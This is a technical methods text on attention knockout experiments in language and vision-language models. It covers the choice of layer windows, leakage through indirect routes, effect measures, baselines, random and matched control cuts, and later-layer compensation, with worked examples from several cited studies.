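In hybrid models, which mix attention layers with recurrent ones, a knockout works in the attention layers, but the recurrent layers can still carry information from the source tokens to the reading tokens. Qwen3.5-2B, which has Gated DeltaNet blocks, is one example. If its answer doesn't change after a knockout in every attention layer, the reading tokens may still have received the source tokens' content through the recurrent state.

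To block that route, the researcher also has to intervene in the recurrent layers. For RWKV-6, another recurrent model, candle_mi can skip the state update at chosen tokens, which hides them from all later tokens in that layer. To hide the source tokens from only some later tokens, a researcher could run each recurrent layer twice, once normally and once with average inputs in place of the source tokens, and use the second output only at those later tokens. This would also block the path through the convolution, because the second run recomputes everything inside the layer. It would roughly double the computation in those layers.

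### Tests to run before the experiment

These checks need only a few prompts:

1. Run the model with a mask that cuts nothing. The output logits should equal those of the normal model, apart from rounding. A larger difference suggests that the custom mask has lost the causal rule or a sliding window.
2. Under `eager`, read out the weights from inside the attention function. Blocked weights should be exactly zero in the chosen layers and heads, and the same edges should still have positive weights elsewhere.
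3. Add up each row of weights. Under logit masking the sum should be one. Under weight zeroing it should be one minus the attention that the blocked tokens held, so a sum of one means that the code renormalises.
4. Stop all tokens outside a stream from reading it, in every layer, and then change its content. For an image, use another picture of the same size, so that the number and positions of the tokens stay the same. The output should not change. If it does, the mask may have rows and columns transposed, a template token may be missing from the groups, or a recurrent layer may be carrying the information.
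5. Change a token near the end of the prompt and compare the states of the tokens before it. In a causal model they should stay the same, with or without the knockout.
6. Record the numerical precision, the backend and the library version, and repeat some of the runs with 32-bit numbers. An effect that disappears at higher precision is probably a rounding error.

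## Choosing which layers to block

A model with 36 layers has 36 edges between the same two tokens, one in each layer, so the researcher has to decide how many to cut at a time.

### Why blocking one layer often has no effect

If the researcher blocks "by" from attending to "Music" in layer 20 alone, "by" may still attend to "Music" in an earlier or later layer, or get the information from "owned". Information that reaches "by" through these indirect routes is called leakage.

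Information can also travel from the source to the reading token through a token between them. This takes two layers, because attention in each layer reads the states that the previous layer produced. Any two of the 36 layers can form such a route, so each intermediate token provides 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 routes. Most of them probably carry nothing the answer depends on, but they all stay open even when the direct edge is cut in all 36 layers. Blocking more layers therefore reduces leakage through other layers but not through other tokens.

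Geva and colleagues repeated their experiment with windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. When they blocked the relation in a single layer of GPT-2 XL, the probability of the answer hardly changed. They suggest that the model processes the relation in several layers. At every other width, blocking the relation still had its effect in earlier layers than blocking the subject. The drops also grew with the width, partly because wider windows leak less information. Geva and colleagues add that cutting more edges stops the model from interpreting the words in context, so a larger drop from a wider window may partly reflect this disruption.

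Blocking more layers may not reveal a route that runs through a third token if the test blocks only the generated tokens. In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models an image and a text that supported different answers, with an instruction about which to follow. They blocked three layers at a time. Stopping the generated tokens from reading the relevant image or text made little difference, even when they extended the block across the deep layers. Stopping the instruction tokens from reading it moved the prediction strongly away from the right answer. Only the words that named the source to follow had this effect. Words about the format of the answer did not, even when the two parts of the instruction swapped places.

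### What each choice of layers can establish

| Layers blocked | What a drop indicates | What no drop indicates |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | Direct reading in this layer supplies something that no other route replaces | The model can do without this layer's edges |
| A window of *k* layers | The same, for the window as a whole | Other layers or other tokens can supply the information |
| All layers | The answer depends on the direct route | Routes through other tokens are enough |
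| One layer and all above it | The reading token still needs something from the source at this depth | Whatever it needs has already crossed, or comes through other tokens |
| One layer and all below it | Reading in higher layers comes too late or is not enough | Reading in higher layers is enough |

Blocking all layers is a sensible first step and takes one run per input. Testa and colleagues, for instance, cut their edges in every layer. If the model still gives the same answer, there is no direct dependence to locate. If it doesn't, blocking fewer layers at a time can show where the dependence lies. *VLA-Trace* treats a route as distributed if blocking all layers does great damage but blocking any one window of layers does little. It treats a large drop from blocking one narrow window as a sign of a bottleneck.

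Its results for the robot model π0.5 include both patterns. On the long tasks of LIBERO-10, stopping the action tokens from reading the images in only part of the network reduced success from 93.5% to 4% at the most vulnerable depth. Stopping them from reading the text in part of the network left success close to normal at every depth, although doing so in all layers reduced it to 39%. By the rule, the images pass through a bottleneck, while the role of the text is distributed. "Distributed" may mean that several layers can each do the whole job, or that each does a small part and the losses become serious only when they add up. The bottleneck may also be fairly wide, because the study blocked up to seven layers at a time, more than a third of this 18-layer model.

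Blocking attention to a source from one layer upward shows when the model no longer needs that source. *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) used this design on prompts that gave a model some context for the task and then a sentence to translate. From English to French, the models could stop reading the context fairly early, and translation improved from about layer 10 as the block's starting layer rose. A block that also covered the sentence had to start much higher to be harmless, and in GPT-Neo and Llama it always hurt translation. When a model no longer needs a source therefore depends on which source the researcher blocks. It also depends on the task. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024), skipping attention in the top layers often did little harm on three of four datasets but reduced performance on arithmetic to chance.

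The opposite design starts the block at the first layer and extends it upward. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) used this design on LLaVA, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2, averaging results over six benchmarks. One version stopped all text tokens from attending to image tokens and copied the image tokens' states unchanged past the blocked layers. Blocking the first six layers this way left performance above 90% of normal in all three models. Performance fell to the level of a model without the image only when the block covered about half the network. Blocking a window of five layers reduced performance most around layer 8 in LLaVA, layer 16 in LLaVA-OneVision and layer 12 in InternVL2, and had little effect at either end of the network.

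Blocking the early layers and blocking the late layers can each be harmless even when the information doesn't cross in the layers between them. For example, if either layer 5 or layer 20 is enough, blocking layers 1 to 10 does no harm because layer 20 is open, and blocking every layer from 11 upward does no harm because layer 5 is open. Blocking both ranges in the same run would destroy the answer. The researcher therefore has to test the middle layers by leaving only them open, as Kaduri and colleagues did with layers 20 to 40 of InternVL2-76B.

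Another option is to divide the network into fixed bands. *Back to the Question* (2026), a study of how irrelevant images mislead a model, compares four bands in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, including one that covers layers 9 to 17. This needs only four runs per route. But if two layers on opposite sides of a boundary can replace each other, blocking either band alone shows no drop.

### How the window distorts the curve

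Researchers usually plot the drop against the layer at the centre of the window. The dip in the plot depends on both the window and the model.

Let the width be an odd number $k = 2h+1$, so that a window centred at layer $c$ covers layers $c-h$ to $c+h$. Suppose first that one layer $e$ is essential and the others don't matter. A window shows a drop whenever it covers $e$, which requires

$$e-h \le c \le e+h$$

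This gives $2h+1 = k$ centres. One essential layer therefore produces a dip $k$ layers wide.

Now suppose that any single layer from $a$ to $b$ can do the job alone. The answer fails only if the window covers all of them, so the window must start at or before $a$ and end at or after $b$:

$$c-h \le a \quad \text{and} \quad c+h \ge b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b-h \le c \le a+h$$

The number of centres is $(a+h)-(b-h)+1 = k-(b-a)$. If this is zero or negative, no window shows a drop.

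With $k = 9$, $h$ is 4. If layer 12 is essential, the nine windows centred on layers 8 to 16 show a drop. If any one of layers 10 to 14 is enough, only the five windows centred on those layers show a drop. The process that involves five layers therefore produces the narrower dip. Both dips are centred on layer 12, so their position doesn't distinguish the two processes.

If instead all five layers from 10 to 14 are essential, a window that covers any of them shows a drop, and the dip is $k+(b-a)$ centres wide. The three cases separate only when the researcher changes $k$:

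| Width of window | Layer 12 is essential | Any of layers 10 to 14 is enough | All of layers 10 to 14 are essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 11 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 13 |
| 11 | 11 | 7 | 15 |

The width of a dip therefore doesn't measure how many layers the process behind it spans. Several values of $k$ are needed, and the smallest window that produces a drop is especially informative because its size equals the number of interchangeable layers.

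Real curves are less clear-cut, because a layer can contribute only part of what the answer needs. Suppose each of layers 10 to 14 contributes 10 percentage points and the losses add up. With $k = 9$, the drop is 50 points when the window is centred on any of layers 10 to 14, and it shrinks by 10 points for each layer the centre moves outside that range. At half its depth, the dip is nine layers wide, the same as for one essential layer. Blocking one layer at a time would distinguish the two cases, because it would produce five small drops here instead of one large one.

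The ends of the network and the step size also affect how many windows show a drop. If layer 2 is essential and $k$ is 9, only windows centred on layers 1 to 6 show a drop, because no window is centred below layer 1. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) moves a four-layer window two layers at a time, so an essential layer normally falls in two windows. A set of four interchangeable layers falls entirely within one window or none, depending on where it starts.

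### A window test on models that see and hear

*From Senses to Decisions* tested several widths before choosing one. It examined the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of two models that process video with sound, Qwen2.5-Omni and Video-SALMONN2 Plus. Most experiments used the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni, which has 36 layers. The 7-billion-parameter versions have 28.

The main questions came from eight tasks in AV-SpeakerBench, a multiple-choice test in which a cue in the sound often leads to an answer in the picture, or the reverse. One example is "Who speaks right before the notebook is opened?" The task sizes add up to 2,081 questions, although the printed total is 2,281. The study used logit masking, kept only questions that the model answered correctly, and measured the relative change in the probability of the chosen letter.

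The study tested windows of $k$ = 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 layers on one task, speaker recognition. It cut three routes: video to question, audio to question, and question to last position. Windows of one and three layers produced shallow, noisy drops, which the study attributes to information passing through the remaining edges. With eleven layers, the drop from cutting the question-to-last-position route spread so far that the curve no longer recovered near the end of the network. Seven and nine layers both gave clear results, but the study chose seven because it preserved the recovery better and because nine would cover almost a third of a 28-layer model. Seven layers cover a quarter of that model and about a fifth of the 36-layer one.

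The counting argument explains the lost recovery. If layer 30 of 36 is essential, an eleven-layer window produces a drop at centres 25 to 35, which leaves only one point to show the recovery. A seven-layer window produces a drop at centres 27 to 33, which leaves three. With the seven-layer window, the curve recovers four layers after the last essential layer, so the recovery does not mark the layer where the transfer ends.

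With this window, the study found a sequence of steps:

1. In early to middle layers, video frames exchange information with one another, which matters for almost every task. Sound segments hardly need to, probably because the audio encoder has already combined them. Exchange between sound and video matters when a task requires matching them closely, and most of it consists of sound tokens reading video tokens. Each frame comes just before its sound in the input, so the sound can read the frame, but the frame can't read the sound.
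2. In middle layers, the question tokens take in information from the video and the sound. The letter of the correct option collects most of what the answer needs, partly from the video and sound directly and partly through the rest of the question.
3. In late layers, the last position reads the question. Stopping it from reading the video or the sound directly has almost no effect.

These steps occurred in the same order and at about the same depth at other frame rates and at a lower image resolution, but the size of the drops changed. In the speech recognition task, blocking attention from the question to the video lowered the probability by about 10% at two frames per second and by 4.2% at one.

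The study then tested prompts with several separate images and sounds, taken from AV-Odyssey. The model had to match one reference, such as a sound, to one of four candidates, such as images. In the most common arrangement, the candidates came first, then the question, the reference and the option letters. With this order, information reached the last position by two parallel routes, one from the candidates and the question through the reference, and the other from the candidates through the option letters. Blocking the letters of the wrong options raised the probability of the right answer, which suggests that the options compete.

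The study also blocked attention at every layer from a chosen one to the last. At layer 31, the last position's attention to the video rose sharply, but the tokens receiving it were attention sinks. Blocking the last position's attention to the video from layer 31 onward left accuracy at 42.24%. Blocking all text tokens' attention to both video and sound gave 42.52%.

As a stricter test, the study deleted the video and sound tokens after layer 26 and the question tokens, except for the options, after layer 29. No other token can attend to a deleted token, so deletion also blocks indirect routes, in which information from that token passes through a third one. On WorldSense, a different benchmark, accuracy was 46.23% with these deletions and 45.75% without. Both tests measure only accuracy, and a model can become less certain of its answer without changing it, so some information may still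 cross in the late layers.

### Leaving the indirect routes open

Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Fail?*, instead blocked one layer at a time. They used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model with 36 layers, and 3,500 questions from GQA, which labels the reasoning steps in each question and marks where the relevant objects are in the picture. At each layer, they stopped the answer position from reading the relevant object's tokens by zeroing those attention weights and renormalising the rest, which has the same effect as logit masking.

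They left the indirect routes open on purpose. They argue that closing all of them would require intervening in every layer at once, so the experiment could no longer show which layer mattered. Their curve therefore measures only what direct reading at each depth adds while the other routes stay open.

For comparison, they replaced the object's states at one layer with the average state of all image tokens. This affects every token that reads the object from that layer on, so it covers the indirect routes as well. The table shows the largest fall in the log-probability of the right answer across layers, for questions the model answered correctly:

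| Reasoning step | Object's state replaced | Direct reading blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an object | 0.975 | 0.074 |
| Following a relation, such as "to the right of" | 0.894 | 0.164 |
| Checking a property or relation | 1.134 | 0.050 |
| Retrieving a property, such as a colour | 0.918 | 0.224 |

A fall of 0.074 means the probability is about 7% lower, and a fall of 0.975 means it is about 62% lower. So the model depends heavily on the object, but very little on reading it directly in any particular layer.

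Gupta and colleagues link failures to find an object mainly to the MLPs, because switching off the MLP at the answer position affected right and wrong answers very differently, while blocking direct attention did not. The small attention effect is weak support for this, since it would also appear if several layers could replace one another, or if the question tokens carried the object's information to the answer position. Repeating the knockout with wider windows of layers would test the first possibility, and blocking the question tokens' attention to the object would test the second.

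A clear effect from a single layer is more convincing than the lack of one, because leakage can hide a dependence but not create one. Gupta and colleagues found such an effect for questions about relations. Blocking direct reading lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.298 when the model had answered wrongly and by 0.164 when it had answered correctly. The difference was concentrated in the last eight layers and peaked at layer 33 in two separate runs.

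This seems to conflict with the finding in *From Senses to Decisions* that the last position hardly reads the video directly. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they also selected questions and measured effects differently. *From Senses to Decisions* ran its window experiments only on correctly answered questions, where Gupta and colleagues also found the smaller effect. Its test of the last layers measured accuracy, and a drop of this size may not show up in accuracy.

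*VLA-Trace*, by contrast, uses windows to limit leakage. Neither design's results can be calculated from the other's. Let $D(S)$ be the drop from blocking a set of layers $S$. If two layers can replace each other, $D(\{1\})$ and $D(\{2\})$ are both zero but $D(\{1,2\})$ is large, so the single-layer drops add up to less than $D(\{1,2\})$. If both layers are essential, blocking either one destroys the answer and blocking the other as well adds little, so the single-layer drops add up to more than $D(\{1,2\})$. Running both designs on the same inputs shows which case applies.

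A researcher can also close the indirect routes and still learn something about depth. This takes two runs, one that blocks every other token from reading the source from layer $\ell$ upward and one that starts the block at $\ell+1$. Only layer $\ell$ differs between them, so the difference between their drops measures what reading the source in layer $\ell$ adds when no higher layer can read it. Gupta and colleagues' curve measures a different contribution, because all the other layers stay open.

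### What a drop in early layers means

Each layer works with the output of the layers below it, so blocking attention in an early layer also removes input that later steps need. A large drop from an early block therefore doesn't by itself show that the model combines the two streams there.

Suppose image information reaches the question tokens in layers 8 to 12, the model works out at those tokens which door the question is about in layers 13 to 18, and the result moves to the last position in layers 20 to 25. Blocking attention from the question tokens to the image in layers 8 to 12 would ruin the answer, even though the model doesn't identify the door until layers 13 to 18. The knockout shows in which layers the information has to reach the question tokens. The model may use that information later, possibly in the MLPs, which have no attention edges to cut.

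Zhang, Xu and colleagues found signs of such a delay. At each layer, they converted the states of the instruction tokens into scores for the two competing answers. The answer that followed the instruction scored higher about half the time in shallow layers, which is chance, and over 95% of the time in deeper layers. They conclude that shallow layers bring in information from both the image and the text, and that deeper layers choose between them. The choice could form somewhat earlier than it appears in the scores, because the conversion is designed for the final layer and may give inaccurate scores if earlier layers represent the answers differently.

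An early drop can also come from processing within one input, before the model combines it with the other. In LLaVA-OneVision, Palacios and colleagues found that blocking the text tokens from attending to the image up to about layer 12 did little harm, but freezing the image tokens between layers 6 and 12 did great damage. The model was still processing the image tokens in those layers, before it used them in the text tokens. Similarly, *From Senses to Decisions* measured early drops when it blocked attention between video frames. These drops show that the model relies on attention between frames, but they don't show that it has already combined the frames with the question.

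In the door example, the researcher could block attention from all text tokens to the image from layer 13 upward to separate the transfer of image information from its later use. If the answer stays the same, the text tokens received the image information they needed before layer 13. Blocking attention between question tokens in layers 13 to 18 would then test whether they still need to exchange information to find the door. If that has no effect either, the remaining processing may happen in each token's own MLPs, which attention knockout can't test.

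## Measuring the effect and choosing controls

Researchers must report the change a knockout causes in the output as a number, and different measures can rank the same two routes differently. Cutting thousands of edges can also disturb a model regardless of what those edges carry, so the number means little without comparison runs.

### Five measures of the effect

Let $p$ be the probability of the answer in the intact run and $p'$ its probability with the cut.

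| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Relative change in probability | $(p'-p)/p$ |
| Change in log-probability | $\ln p' - \ln p$, in units called nats |
| Change in margin | change in $\ln(p_a/p_b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are two candidate answers |
| Change in accuracy | change in the share of questions the model answers correctly |
| Change in probe accuracy | change in the share of internal states that a fixed classifier labels correctly |

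A fall in an answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.45 is a relative change of −50%, or a loss of 0.69 nats. A fall from 0.10 to 0.05 gives the same two figures, although the model would rarely have given that answer even without the knockout.

Relative changes in probability are not comparable between tasks with different numbers of options. Suppose the cut removes all the information the model uses to choose an answer, so the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.90 to chance. With two options, it falls to 0.50, a relative change of −44%. With four options the change is −72%, and with an open answer it can approach −100%. Dividing the fall by the original probability's distance from chance, $(p-p')/(p-g)$, where $g$ is the probability of a correct guess, gives 1 for a complete loss in every case. This ratio becomes unstable when $p$ is close to $g$.

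For a single question, the relative change in probability and the change in log-probability contain the same information, but their averages across questions can differ, even in sign. If nine answers lose half their probability and a tenth rises from 0.01 to 0.10, the mean relative change is +45%, but the mean change in log-probability is −0.39 nats. A single large drop can dominate the mean change in log-probability. An answer that falls from 0.9 to 0.000001 loses 13.7 nats, about as much as 20 answers that lose half their probability.

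Both measures also fall when probability moves to words that aren't candidate answers, for example when the model starts with "The" instead of an option letter. If the right answer's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.30 and its competitor's from 0.20 to 0.10, the relative change is −50%, but the margin stays at $\ln 3$, or 1.10. The margin equals the difference between the two answers' logits, so other words don't affect it. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, solve the same problem by rescaling the probabilities of the four option letters to sum to one.

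A margin is most useful when each candidate stands for a different source of information. *Deneb-Vritra* examines Laya, a model that scores answer options, each with a name and a description. The study pairs the names with the wrong descriptions, then subtracts the score of the option with the right description from the score of the option with the right name. A positive margin means that the name outweighs the description.

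Accuracy changes only when the model's choice changes. With two options, a drop in the correct answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.55 leaves accuracy the same, but a much smaller drop from 0.52 to 0.48 makes the answer wrong.

### Reading the effect from a frozen probe

Some tokens, such as image tokens, have no output of their own to measure. To see how a cut affects them, a researcher can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on their states in intact runs, then freeze the probe and apply it to their states in the knockout run.

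In their segmentation study, Wu and colleagues hid all image tokens with a given label from every image token. A separate linear probe at each layer predicted the object class of each image patch. They chose images in which the probe at the start of the language model mislabelled some patches, such as ceiling as "sky", and tracked how many patches still had the wrong label in later layers. The errors disappeared faster than usual when they hid the "sky" tokens, and more slowly when they hid the "ceiling" tokens. Since the two cuts had opposite effects, general disturbance is unlikely to explain both. However, they counted a patch as corrected once it lost the wrong label, even if its new label was also wrong. A frozen probe may also misclassify states that the cut has made unlike those in its training data.

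A probe shows what information the states contain, which may differ from what the model uses. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B a picture with a marked shape and asked which of four shapes in another picture matched it. The model answered 41% of the questions correctly, while a probe on the state at the answer position reached 64%. Removing or amplifying the part of the state that the probe used changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. A fall in probe accuracy after a knockout therefore shows that the knockout removed information from the states, but the model's answer may not have depended on that information.

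### Which questions to include

Many experiments keep only the questions that the intact model answers correctly, because a wrong answer gives little evidence that the necessary information moved from one part of the input to the other. This selection makes harmless cuts look harmful. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a cut changes 60 right answers to wrong and 60 wrong answers to right. Accuracy over all questions stays at 60%. Accuracy over the 600 selected questions starts at 100%, so it can only fall, and here it falls to 90%.

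The selected questions also include lucky guesses. If the model knows the answer to 60% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, it answers 70% correctly, and one in seven of its correct answers is a guess. Applying a control cut to the same questions shows how much of the drop comes from the selection. The selection also hides any route that misleads the model, because cutting such a route helps mainly on questions the model gets wrong.

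The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Measuring only the first token can miss an effect. "New York" and "New Jersey" both start with "New", so a cut could change which answer the model prefers without changing the measured probability. Averaging log probabilities over tokens understates the effect. If the two tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, and a cut lowers the first to 0.4, the answer's log probability falls by 0.69 nats, but the average per token falls by only 0.35. Summing over tokens avoids this, but longer answers have more tokens at which to lose probability, so a margin is easiest to interpret when the candidates have the same number of tokens.

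### A baseline without the second stream

A model may answer "What colour is the banana?" correctly without using the image, so a knockout experiment needs a baseline that measures how well the model does without the second stream. Suppose accuracy is 70% with the image, 60% without it, and 62% when the image is present but the attention is cut. The image adds 10 points and the cut removes 8 of them, or 80% of the image's benefit.

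In *Deneb-Vritra*, deleting every description lowered the accuracy of one version of Laya only from 86.4% to 83.8%. Blocking attention to the descriptions on these questions would probably have shown little effect, whatever the model did with them. When the names were moved onto the wrong descriptions, the same version followed the name on 58.8% of questions and the description on 33.1%. A knockout can clearly show which of the two the model uses only on these conflicting questions.

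A blank image of the same size is a better baseline than no image because it keeps the token positions unchanged, but it may also need to leave out any labels or markers drawn on the original. When Zhang replaced everything except the markers with grey in one test of InternVL3.5-8B, a score for matching points between the pictures fell only from 0.804 to 0.780, so the markers alone had carried most of the information.

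An unrelated photograph can also serve as a baseline, but only if performance on it can still fall. Kadir and Sonntag asked a model which of four objects a photograph showed, and measured how much performance dropped when they blocked chosen attention heads from reading the image. They then subtracted the drop for a photograph of something not among the options. This second drop was close to zero, probably because the model was already guessing, so subtracting it could not correct for much general damage. They therefore added a control question that could be answered from the text alone. Blocking attention to the text lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.23 to 0.78, which confirmed that performance on this control could fall.

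The knockout run and its baseline should differ only in the cut being tested. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) blocked generated tokens from attending to the image. Some runs also blocked the question tokens from attending to it. The baseline for those runs blocked the question tokens too, so the difference measured only the effect of blocking the generated tokens.

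They also tested whether text could replace the image. Qwen2.5-VL-32B had to count objects of a given colour, reasoning step by step. With a written list of all the objects and their colours, the knockout no longer reduced performance. It still did with a list that omitted the colours, and with unrelated text of the same length. The model could therefore do without the image because of the list's content, not because of the extra text.

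### Counting repaired and broken answers

A change in accuracy is the number of answers a cut repairs minus the number it breaks. With $r$ repaired answers and $b$ broken ones among $n$ questions, the change is $(r-b)/n$, and its standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,r+b-\frac{(r-b)^2}{n}\,}$$

If a cut breaks 30 of 1,000 answers and repairs 10, accuracy falls by 2 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 3.2. If it breaks 130 and repairs 110, accuracy also falls by 2 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 5 to a rise of 1. The second cut affects six times as many answers, which readers can't tell from the change in accuracy alone.

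*Back to the Question* (November 2026) counts both directions. It gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 9,052 multiple-choice questions about single images, then repeated them with five irrelevant images, called distractors, added to each. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose it in every rotation of the options. The distractors turned 2,323 right answers wrong and left 4,118 right. The study then cut edges in layers 9 to 17 and counted how many of the 2,323 wrong answers each cut repaired and how many of the 4,118 right answers it broke:

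| Cut in layers 9 to 17 | Repaired (95% interval) | Broken (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No other token reads the distractors | 56% (54–58) | 5% (4–5) |
| Text after the images stops reading the distractors | 47% (45–49) | 5% (4–6) |
| Each image stops reading everything before it | 10% (9–12) | 57% (55–58) |
| Last position stops reading the distractors | 3% (3–4) | 2% (1–2) |

Blocking all text tokens from attending to the distractors corrected about 1,090 answers and broke about 200. Blocking only the last position corrected about 70 and broke about 80, so accuracy on these questions barely changed. Even when applied in all 28 layers, blocking only the last position corrected just 3%. The distractors therefore reduce accuracy mainly through the other text tokens, such as those of the question.

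The intervals come from a bootstrap. The study drew questions at random, with replacement, until it had as many as in the original sample, recalculated the percentage, and repeated this 10,000 times. Each interval spans the middle 95% of the results. The intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of questions, but not how much the result depends on the mix of benchmarks. Over half of the 2,323 wrong answers came from one benchmark, CLEVR. Blocking attention from each image to the input before it repaired 4% of the wrong answers on CLEVR but 53% on BLINK, which supplied only 89 of the wrong answers. The average of the five benchmarks' percentages is 20%, twice the pooled figure.

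Because the study used logit masking, the repairs could come from removing the distractors' content or from giving the relevant image more attention. The attention figures favour the first explanation. On average, question tokens gave 10 to 15% of their attention to images, and the relevant image received 23 to 39% of that share. The distractors therefore received at most about 12% of all attention, so masking them would increase the remaining weights by at most about 13%. Individual heads may differ from this average.

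The study's baseline supports the same explanation. Black images of the same size as the distractors lowered accuracy, averaged over the rotations, by 2.4 points, while the real distractors lowered it by 13.1. The extra length therefore accounts for only part of the drop.

The 57% in the third row is harder to interpret. That cut also stopped the images from attending to the start of the prompt, which contains the attention sink, and it applied to the relevant image as well as the distractors. Some of the damage may therefore come from the missing sink rather than from the lost exchange between images.

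### Control cuts

A knockout result is more convincing if similar knockouts elsewhere have less effect. The simplest control blocks the same number of randomly chosen edges in the same layers. This control needs to be repeated with many random sets of edges, because blocking any one set may be unusually harmful or harmless.

Kadir and Sonntag tested sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that other methods had identified as important for reading images. Preventing one such set from reading the image lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.126 more with the relevant photograph than with the unrelated one. The average difference for 250 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer was −0.001. They also tried steering, which forces the heads to attend to one part of the image. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84 under steering, so a comparison with only one random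 set could have made the identified heads look either powerful or useless.

The number of draws also limits how strong the evidence can be. If $b$ of $R$ random sets do at least as well as the tested set, the p-value is $(b+1)/(R+1)$. With 20 draws, it can't fall below 1/21, or 0.048. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets of heads, so a standard correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, which would raise 1/21 to 0.57. With 250 draws, the lowest possible p-value is 0.004, or 0.048 after the correction.

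Random edges may carry much less attention than the edges under test, so another control matches the amount of attention. Kadir and Sonntag tested heads that gave the image three to six times as much attention as the random heads did. They therefore also blocked the 100 heads that gave the image the most attention. The score was −0.002, so the amount of attention alone did not explain the effect.

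A researcher can also block a route that should be irrelevant. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Laya computes each option's score from a marker token. Blocking each marker's attention to its own option's name in four layers reduced the share of questions on which the model followed a misplaced name from 66.9% to 16.2%. Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the other options or the text in the same layers had no effect. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) uses an even more closely matched control. It blocks the attention edges between a cultural item and its associated identity, then the corresponding edges for another identity in the same prompt.

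Zhang combined several of these controls. In the shape-matching task, 32 heads let tokens of the second picture read the first. Blocking this lowered accuracy by 17.4 points on 500 questions, but it also gave many states an unusual length. On 49% of the questions, the length fell outside the range that covers 98% of intact runs. Zhang therefore tried two changes that preserve each token's total attention to the first picture:

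| Change to the 32 heads | Drop on all questions | Drop where the state's length stayed normal |
|---|---|---|
| Block attention to the first picture | 17.4 | 3.1 |
| Spread it evenly over the first picture | 17.2 | 18.0 |
| Shuffle it among the tokens of the first picture | 18.2 | 19.3 |

Judging by the first row alone, unusual states could have caused much of the effect. The 3.1 figure may also be too low, because the cut may have least affected the questions with normal states. The other two rows avoid the problem and show that accuracy depends on where the heads attend. None of the ten random sets of heads or the three sets matched for attention lowered accuracy by more than 3.6 points under any of the three changes.

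Controls are also necessary when a knockout improves a model's answers. *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (2026) rescales the value vectors of selected image tokens to reduce a model's mistakes about relations between objects. Rescaling the same number of random tokens also improved the results, but by less. So if a knockout corrects an answer, that alone doesn't show that it blocked a harmful route.

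### Groups of very different sizes

*How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B represents an image with 576 tokens and that LLaVA-1.6-7B typically uses between 576 and 2,304. A question may have only 12 tokens. Stopping 12 question tokens from reading 576 image tokens cuts 6,912 edges in each layer, while stopping the last position from reading the 12 question tokens cuts only 12. If the first cut has the larger effect, that may simply be because it changes more of the computation.

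Blocking equal numbers of tokens doesn't make the comparison fair. Twelve random image tokens make up 2% of the image, and their neighbours probably show much the same thing, whereas the 12 question tokens are the entire question. Ranking the inputs by how much attention they receive gives yet another order. In *Back to the Question*, the last position gave more than 90% of its attention to text and, averaged over layers, only 3.6% to a single image.

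It is fairer to give each route a control of the same size, subtract the control's effect from the route's, and compare the results. Kadir and Sonntag did this with four pictures arranged in a two-by-two grid. They hid one picture from the chosen heads, either the one containing the answer or another, so each cut removed a quarter of the grid. For eight of the 12 sets of heads, hiding the relevant picture lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.18 to 0.38 more than hiding another. For the remaining four, the difference was at most 0.007.

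### Intervals over questions

Confidence intervals should come from resampling independent units. A model's answers to several questions about one image, or to several rotations of one question's options, tend to be right or wrong together, so treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. Osaka and colleagues therefore resampled whole images. They also kept each intact result paired with its knockout result, which removes the variation that both runs share.

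Such an interval doesn't account for a search over layers. If a researcher tries many windows and reports the one with the largest drop, some of that drop is due to chance. *Deneb-Vritra* chose its layers on two types of question and tested them on two others. On those other types, the same cut reduced the share of misplaced names that the model followed from 75.0% to 19.4%, so the effect was not a product of the search.

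### When later layers compensate

Even if the softmax shifts no attention to duplicate tokens after a cut, later layers may compensate by getting the same information another way.

Suppose a route adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer, and a later layer adds another 0.5 by reading the image directly. When the researcher cuts the route, the later layer's input no longer contains the answer, and that layer's contribution rises to 2.2. The logit falls only from 2.5 to 2.2, although the route had supplied 2.0. If the researcher held the later layer's contribution at 0.5, the drop would be 2.0.

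Wu, Zhang and Zhou looked for compensation in LLaVA-1.6-7B by blocking the route from image to question in all 32 layers. They used six types of question from GQA, with at least 900 correctly answered examples of each. They estimated how much information the average states of the image and question tokens contained about the answer, rather than measuring accuracy. They divided this information into four parts: information found in both sets of tokens, only in the image tokens, only in the question tokens, and available only from the two combined.

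On questions about spatial relations, the cut slowed the early growth of the information found only in the question tokens, but this information then rose sharply in late layers to 23.14 bits, compared with 21.48 in the intact run. The information available only from the combination rose from 0.85 to 1.07 bits. Wu, Zhang and Zhou conclude that late layers compensate for the blocked route, which raises the total. On questions about choosing an attribute or a category, the total changed by only about 1 to 2%, which they attribute to overlap between what the image and the text provide. Under either explanation, the intact model could have used the route even if cutting it caused only a small drop in the final answer.

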